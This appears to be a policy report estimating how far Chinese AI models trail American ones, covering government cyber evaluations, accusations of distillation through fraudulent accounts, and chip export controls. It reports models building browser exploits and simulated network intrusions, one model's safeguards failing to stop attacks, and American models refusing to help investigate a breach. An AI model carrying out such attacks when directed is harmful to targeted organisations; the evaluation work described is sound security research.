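In its first evaluation, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best of the three, V3.1, trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI did not express the gap in months.

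Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released that November, was the most capable Chinese model up to then. CAISI found it level with GPT-5 on some tests of knowledge and mathematics but far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, where it solved 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. That seems a little ungenerous, since K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, compared with 36.7% for V3.1.

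The May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the first of these to lead with a figure measured in months. V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on some benchmarks and far behind on others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 74% | 81% |
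| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI chose different benchmarks and found a gap of about eight months.

Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the US models overall and four months behind in cyber.

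The test results are weak evidence that China had gained two months on the United States since V4 Pro. CAISI has scores for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on eight benchmarks, and on seven of them the two models are within about two percentage points of each other. GLM-5.2 led by seven points on the eighth, CTF-Archive-Diamond, but CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score there from a subset of the tasks. Some of the apparent progress may also be due to a change in the tests. In May, ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark in the abstract reasoning domain, so it carried a fifth of the weight, and V4 Pro did badly on it. CAISI left it out of the benchmarks for GLM-5.2.

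### Kimi K3

CAISI tested K3 together with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and only on cyber tasks. The institutes published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026 and updated the report on 12 August.

The first test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from causing a crash up to running any code the attacker likes. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI's report earlier that month had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points should not carry much weight.)

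On that score alone, K3 was not far behind some American models, such as Opus 4.8, which had scored 38% in the earlier report. But K3 did not reach the final stage, full code execution, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. This difference matters more to an attacker than the score, because code execution gives control of the target, while a crash only disrupts it.

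The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Because K3 made so few attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%.

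UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way to complete the attack.

The institutes called these results preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas other models' scores came from a wider range of tasks. They did not estimate the gap in months or test K3 on science, mathematics or ordinary programming. K3 could therefore be narrowing the gap quickly in general abilities, as some analysts expected, even if the two governments are right about its hacking ability.

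### Later estimates

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports the company's results, in which the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, another test of finding software flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%.

The ExploitBench figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's. Z.ai tested the model in three "revisions" and gave it credit for any stage it reached in at least one of them, according to its notes on *GLM-5.3*. A model with a 30% chance of reaching a stage each time would reach it at least once 66% of the time, if the three chances are independent. Still, the improvement on GLM-5.2 was real. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and found that its ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*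 (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has over twice its predecessor's attack-code ability").

The research group Epoch AI has its own index of cyber ability. Its *Open-weight models* found in October that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index, at the level that the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, had reached six to seven months earlier. For overall ability, Epoch AI had put the average gap since January at four months.

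The most recent estimate is also the smallest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Date | Model | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
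| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

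### Why the estimates differ

The biggest reason is probably that developers could see some of the tests in advance. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* analysed 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open models barely changed the recent results. The post attributes the larger gap on private benchmarks to developers of open models failing to remove test questions from their training data, training their models for particular tests, or both.

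The post measures the time between a closed model first passing a benchmark score and an open model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, so each counts as a gap of 4.3 months. These gaps measure how old the achievements are that Chinese models are now matching. Chinese models may take more or less time than that to match today's best American models.

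CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro fits the figure for private benchmarks, and Epoch AI's four-month estimate fits the figure for public ones. But the two organisations may disagree less about ability than these estimates imply. Epoch AI described the average gap on its index as similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's finding was nearly the same, with V4 Pro close to GPT-5 and far below GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how many months a given difference in ability corresponds to.

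The gap also depends on the date used, and correct figures for K3.1 Pro range from 52 to 93 days. Raschka uses the day a company publishes the weights, which for K3.1 Pro was 4 November, when it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open model. But customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and it was then 52 days behind.

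Willison also reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different index from Artificial Analysis, second to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. K3.1 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, the American model it was level with on Raschka's index. When models are this close, a slightly different mix of tests can change the estimated gap by months.

Estimates of the gap in cyber capabilities from mid-2026 agree fairly well. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had also picked, on the institute's own set of 70 short tasks. In simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. UK AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The research firm Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities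 are doubling every six months*.

Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of this range, although the model was much better than GLM-5.2. One possible reason is that the leading models had also improved. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps UK AISI has recorded. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps. But Epoch used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap in cyber capabilities grew.

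Some widely repeated figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Such gaps also shrink as tests become too easy. Analysts can replace old tests with harder ones, but then the series no longer measures the same thing. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* deals with this by dividing the history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and setting the best score in each era to 100.

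Evidence from 2026 suggests that the best Chinese models were usually three to six months behind the best released American ones on familiar public tests, and perhaps six to ten months behind on unfamiliar ones. An estimate of "weeks" is hard to defend except on a favourable index soon after a release.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead in AI. When CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the centre, described them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and added that "American AI dominates". A sceptic might suspect CAISI of choosing tests that make Chinese models look bad.

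CAISI answers that it committed to the full set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw the results. It also ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly.

This is a good answer to the charge of picking results, though a set of tests fixed in advance can still favour one side. Better evidence of CAISI's honesty is that its results on GLM-5.2 agree with those of UK AISI, and its eight-month figure for V4 Pro is within the range that the LessWrong post found on other people's private benchmarks. CAISI has also published findings that don't suit Lutnick's account. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less to use than a comparable DeepSeek one, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

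A more technical objection is that one number cannot describe a model. The formula puts ability on a single scale, so it assumes that a model which is better at hard mathematics is also better at hacking by a predictable amount. V4 Pro doesn't fit this assumption well, since it nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solves less than half as many hacking challenges. CAISI defends the formula as simple and good at predicting results, and it made a separate cyber calculation for GLM-5.2. But giving every domain equal weight is a judgement about what matters, and someone interested in factory software would choose other weights and get a different number of months.

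PortBench raises a different problem, because CAISI built it and has not made it public. Outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair, but publishing them would let developers train models on them. It is therefore sensible to use public and private tests together and report where they disagree, as CAISI did for V4 Pro.

Small choices in testing can also change the scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so it used the prompt. UK AISI says that it probably underestimates open models slightly because it did not try every way of improving their performance. For the cyber and general ability tests, developers' outer safeguards on the American models were switched off so that the models would not refuse. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse more often.

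### What tests of released models leave out

CAISI compares released models, but companies train and use models for some time before releasing them. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies held back their best models for five months on average and Chinese companies for two, a measured gap of four months would mean a real gap of seven. If Chinese companies held theirs back longer, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one. Comparisons based on open weights would also leave out a Chinese developer's best model if the developer kept it closed.

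Private tests reduce the problem of models trained for the test but don't remove it, because developers can train on the kinds of task that benchmarks usually contain without seeing the questions. The LessWrong post suggests that the gap may be even larger in real work than on private benchmarks, since the big closed laboratories have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, but it labels this as speculation. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, also expects closed laboratories to benefit from training directly on users' feedback. But he does not dismiss good Chinese results. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for the model's scores is that Z.ai is very good at its job.

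A capability gap also doesn't measure how much computing power each country has to run its models, which affects what the models can do. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours when it was allowed two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million. So if two countries had the same model, but one had only a fifth as much computing power to run it, its hackers could use a fifth as many tokens for each attempt, which might limit them to tasks less than a third as long. Or they could use the full number of tokens and make a fifth as many attempts.

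Lower prices partly make up for this. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts only help if the model has some chance of success and doesn't always get stuck at the same step.

The cyber tests are the most relevant to whether the competition involves arms, because military hackers write exploits. A model can be months behind and still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. The same ability also helps defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to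 investigate a breach after American models refused to help.

None of these tests measures a military version of a model. An army can train an open-weight model further on secret data, remove its refusals and connect it to its own tools. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include any version with the model's own safeguards removed, or one that the PLA, China's armed forces, had adapted. The AI gap between the two countries' forces depends on which models each has adopted and how well its soldiers can use them. This is not the same as the gap between American closed models and Chinese open ones, since the Pentagon can download K3 as easily as the PLA can.

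## The dispute over training Chinese models on American outputs

Unlike Kimi K3, Claude and GPT are closed models, so Chinese developers can't download them. But they can ask these models questions and train their own models on the answers. American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers have done this on a huge scale, often through false accounts, and that it explains much of their progress. If so, the capability gap partly reflects how easily Chinese developers can access American models.

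### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate. A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Given a photograph, it might assign 90% to "wolf", 9% to "dog" and almost nothing to "car". A smaller "student" model that learns to match these probabilities learns more than it would from the label "wolf" alone, because they also show that wolves look far more like dogs than like cars.

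Customers of a chatbot usually see only its text, so distilling a language model mostly means collecting the teacher model's answers and training the student model to predict them. The teacher can also write practice problems or grade the student's attempts. Those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the student can learn from them without copying the teacher's answers.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used the technique for its open model Olmo 3, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Toner says people largely accept researchers using another company's outputs, provided the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

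The dispute is about developers who build competing models. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs for this purpose, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but Chinese customers get around this through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes these resellers as running large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests for training data with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

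### What a student can learn

A model can learn a useful skill from a small number of good answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then trained a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on them. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

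In its R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model. The model solved 47% of the problems in a school mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when trained instead on answers from R1, a stronger model.

But somebody first has to train a capable student model. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

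The amount of copied text is a poor measure of how much it helped, because small amounts of data can matter a great deal late in training. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic first reported contained 2,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), they came to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek also used only about 0.2% of V3's chip time for post-training, the stage that made the model a useful assistant.

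### The accusations

Complaints about DeepSeek go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then at the White House, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

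In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, to grade answers against a set of criteria, and to suggest politically safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

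In a June letter to two senators, which Reuters saw and The Standard reported, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

The US government had taken up the issue by then. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's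 Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

On 20 November two committees of the House of Representatives went further, concluding in a joint report that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models and that American firms are helping to supply the training data (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, Finding 3).

### What outsiders can check

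| Source | Main claim | Evidence | Interest in the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February and June 2026 | Four companies made about 45 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's account records, which it has not published | Competes with the companies it accuses and favours chip controls |
| NSA, FBI and CISA, September 2026 | Distillation is central to six companies' development | A detailed public advisory, without the underlying records | Part of a wider US campaign against distillation |
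| House Homeland Security Committee, November 2026 | Much of China's progress depends on extraction | Classified briefings, talks with AI developers, the advisory and other research; the report has a classified annex | Its chairmen want to limit American use of Chinese models |
| Reuters, in AsiaOne, November 2026 | Chinese researchers and companies train on American outputs | Chinese papers, patents and company documents | None obvious |

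The easiest evidence to check comes from Chinese researchers' own papers, which describe their use of American models. These papers show that the practice is common, but most of the examples involve teams training smaller models, and openly published research is very different from the use of thousands of false accounts.

Public evidence about the false accounts comes mainly from Anthropic. The company says that it matched internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to requests, and that it traced some requests to particular DeepSeek researchers or matched them to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Probably only the provider could have collected such evidence, but outsiders must take its word for what the records contain.

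The counts may also include some ordinary use. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges average about 26 per account per day, which an engineer who uses Claude for programming could easily reach. Chinese engineers have good reason to use resellers for normal work. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, warns that the presence of a reseller doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. Anthropic replies that it looks for patterns, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. Ordinary work would not explain such patterns or the requests to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

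The government documents are less independent of Anthropic than they look. The advisory repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures about proxy networks. The House committees used the advisory and consulted frontier developers. They also requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, but these companies use Chinese models, so their records are better evidence of how Americans use the models than of how Chinese companies trained them. The advisory does name three companies and three families of American models that were not in Anthropic's first account, so the agencies must have had other sources.

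Part of the advisory doesn't fit the models' release dates. According to SecureWorld, the advisory describes a campaign that fed the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and lists the American models that DeepSeek targeted. But most of those models, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after V3 and R1. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list are old enough. DeepSeek may have used the others for later versions of its models, some of which kept the old names, but it couldn't have used them for the releases that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

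The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. A better objection is that the figure covers only one training run. The data objection adds little, since ten billion tokens of answers would cost $150,000 at an illustrative $15 per million tokens. An American company had already paid for the expensive part, which was building the model that produced the answers.

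DeepSeek has admitted only that its web data for V3 happened to include answers by OpenAI's models. Such data could lead a Chinese model to sound like ChatGPT, or even call itself ChatGPT, so these signs are poor evidence that its developer deliberately trained it on OpenAI's outputs. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* proposes a better test, in which researchers train new models on the outputs of several known models and identify the linguistic traces each one leaves. They could then look for the same traces in the suspect model.

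The accusation that Chinese developers used false accounts to collect training data is probably true. It is specific, and several American companies have reported similar activity. The evidence that Beijing ran the campaigns is much weaker. The advisory says only that they took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them.

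### The replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In September an embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on it.

Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the collection of American models' outputs might be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

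Training a model on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is a standard technique and is not in itself illegal. Breaking a company's terms of service is usually a civil matter, though creating accounts with false identities may break other laws. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, noted that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The word "theft" is also awkward for American developers, who trained their own models on large amounts of text without asking its owners. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

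Beijing accuses American companies of the same practice. The commerce ministry said in July that "it is understood" that many of them have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026), Hsiao found that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This is good evidence that knowledge flows both ways, but it does little to answer the complaint about false accounts, since Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

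### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side quantified distillation's contribution, and there seems to be no good public estimate of it. SCSP says benchmark results can't separate home-grown progress from the effects of distillation.

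*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes the best argument that distillation has a large effect. Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. The institute thinks this is better explained by Chinese developers repeatedly distilling new American models and releasing their own than by independent innovation. It suggests that without distillation the American lead might be far longer than seven months.

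A steady lag suggests that Chinese developers are following American ones, but they could be learning from published papers, or from the news that a method works, rather than from American models' outputs. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese developers' papers. One example is DeepSeek's work on reducing training costs, which it could not have copied from a chatbot's answers.

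The timing is also awkward for the official's claim. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's general index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns from late 2024, so much of the narrowing may have come before them, and the gap grew while several of them were under way. (Chinese developers may have begun earlier than the advisory says, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.)

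The best Chinese models also don't come from the companies with the most recorded exchanges. Alibaba and MiniMax account for more than 90% of the exchanges Anthropic reported, and DeepSeek for less than 1%, yet in May CAISI named DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model. But Anthropic can count only requests to Claude, and DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models.

The House report also contains evidence against its own finding. It cites an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Because Mythos Preview was not on general sale, Zhipu couldn't simply have bought millions of answers from it. Zhipu may have learned from weaker American models that were on sale, since the advisory says that it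 took data from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it would then have had to do much of the development work itself.

Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, especially in programming and tool use, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason for their progress. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. A better test of this will come if American companies manage to block most distillation. If Chinese models then fall well behind, Kratsios will have been right, unless tighter chip controls caused the gap.

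### Can the leader pull away?

Distillation gives a concrete form to Arbel and Tokson's argument that a leader pulls its followers along. Let L be the leader's ability and F the follower's, measured in points like CAISI's. The follower improves by s points a month through its own work, and also closes a fraction c of the gap each month by learning from the leader:

dF/dt = s + c(L − F)

If the leader improves by g points a month, the gap settles at (g − s)/c, at which point both improve at the same speed. If g is 60, s is 30 and c is 0.1, the gap settles at 300 points, or five months of the leader's progress. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap settles at 900 points, which is only seven and a half months of progress at its new speed. With these values of s and c, the leader could not sustain a lead of more than ten months, however fast it improved.

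So a faster leader gains a larger advantage in ability but not much more time. Halving c at the leader's original speed would lengthen the lead from five months to ten, a bigger increase than doubling the speed would produce. These numbers are made up, and c covers every way of learning from the leader, including distillation. The equation produces a steady lag whichever way matters most, so the steadiness of China's lag can't show that distillation is responsible.

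American companies could reduce copying by selling less access to their models, but they need the revenue. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the companies' business models often depend on providing access on an extreme scale. The September advisory instead recommends giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

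Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so it can only partly reassure people who fear a decisive American or Chinese lead. If one company's AI began to improve itself very quickly, the company could keep its best model for its own use. Followers would then lose access just as the company's lead was growing.

### Copying in the nuclear arms race

Copying by one side doesn't settle whether two countries are in an arms race. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet engineers also took apart American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and built a near-copy, the Tu-4. The Tu-4 is closer to distillation than the bomb is, because the engineers worked from the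 finished product without the plans.

The nuclear competition is still regarded as an arms race, even though Soviet scientists copied an American bomb. When they did so, they already had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. A country that is behind may copy first because that is the quickest way to catch up, and then develop its own designs.

The parallel with Soviet spying doesn't hold where arms are concerned. The Soviet state stole plans for a weapon to build one, whereas the documented campaigns mostly sought skills such as programming and customer service, for companies with products to sell. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but don't tell companies to distil American models, according to Reuters. Chinese military researchers have also used American outputs, but the campaigns against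 Claude would make commercial sense even without that military use.

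## Chip export controls and China's countermeasures

Distillation gives a Chinese developer answers to learn from, but the developer still needs chips to train its model and run it for customers. Since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China has responded by limiting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. But the US government has also approved sales of powerful chips to China, and the Chinese government has told Chinese companies not to buy some of them, which is odd behavior for participants in an arms race.

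### Why computing power matters

Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, because the chips don't have to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. If its users sent and received a trillion tokens a day (an illustrative figure), running the model would take as much computation as its pre-training about every 99 days. A country short of chips has to choose between training better models, running experiments and serving customers.

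Running a model also depends on memory. To generate each token, a chip fetches parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does arithmetic at about 15% of the speed of an H100 but moves data from memory faster. It is therefore good for running models, though poor for training them.

### The first controls and China's replies

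The United States introduced its first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They cut China off from the fastest AI chips, such as the H100, and from many of the machines that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage".

Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough. He said the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", an unusually clear government statement of a relative aim.

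When BIS announced the controls, one of its officials cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, set in the State Council's 2017 plan. No recent Chinese move had prompted the controls. They were a slow reaction to a rival's overall ambitions, much like the Soviet reactions that Gray described.

The next rounds of US export controls mostly responded to what companies did. Nvidia had designed the H800 to stay just inside the 2022 limits, so in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover it, aiming to close loopholes, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, to the controls and put 140 more entities on its trade blacklist, according to *Commerce Department strengthens export controls through new interim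 rules* (2024).

China's countermeasures came much faster. Most involved materials whose supply China dominates, such as gallium and the rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in motors, radars and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

| American move | Chinese move | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: ban on the H800 and similar chips | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite exports | 3 days |
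| 2 December 2024: memory controls and 140 listings | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 day |
| 2 April 2025: new tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | 2 days |
| 29 September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | 9 October 2025: much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |

Export controls take more than three days to write, so Chinese officials had probably prepared these in advance and waited for an occasion to use them. The table is good evidence that China was reacting to US actions. But its April 2025 response was to tariffs, so part of this exchange was a trade war that would have happened without AI.

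China's October 2025 controls copied the American method of regulating goods made in other countries. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Chinese officials would have reviewed case by case any application connected with the most advanced chips or with AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in which China suspended these controls for a year and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries. They have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

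### Washington sells and Beijing declines

In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips and orders. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued at the time that such steps "might buy time" but were no substitute for investing in American research and talent.

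The administration reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to the deal that had restarted shipments of rare-earth magnets. If Lutnick was right, a Chinese countermeasure had succeeded in getting the United States to loosen its restrictions. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

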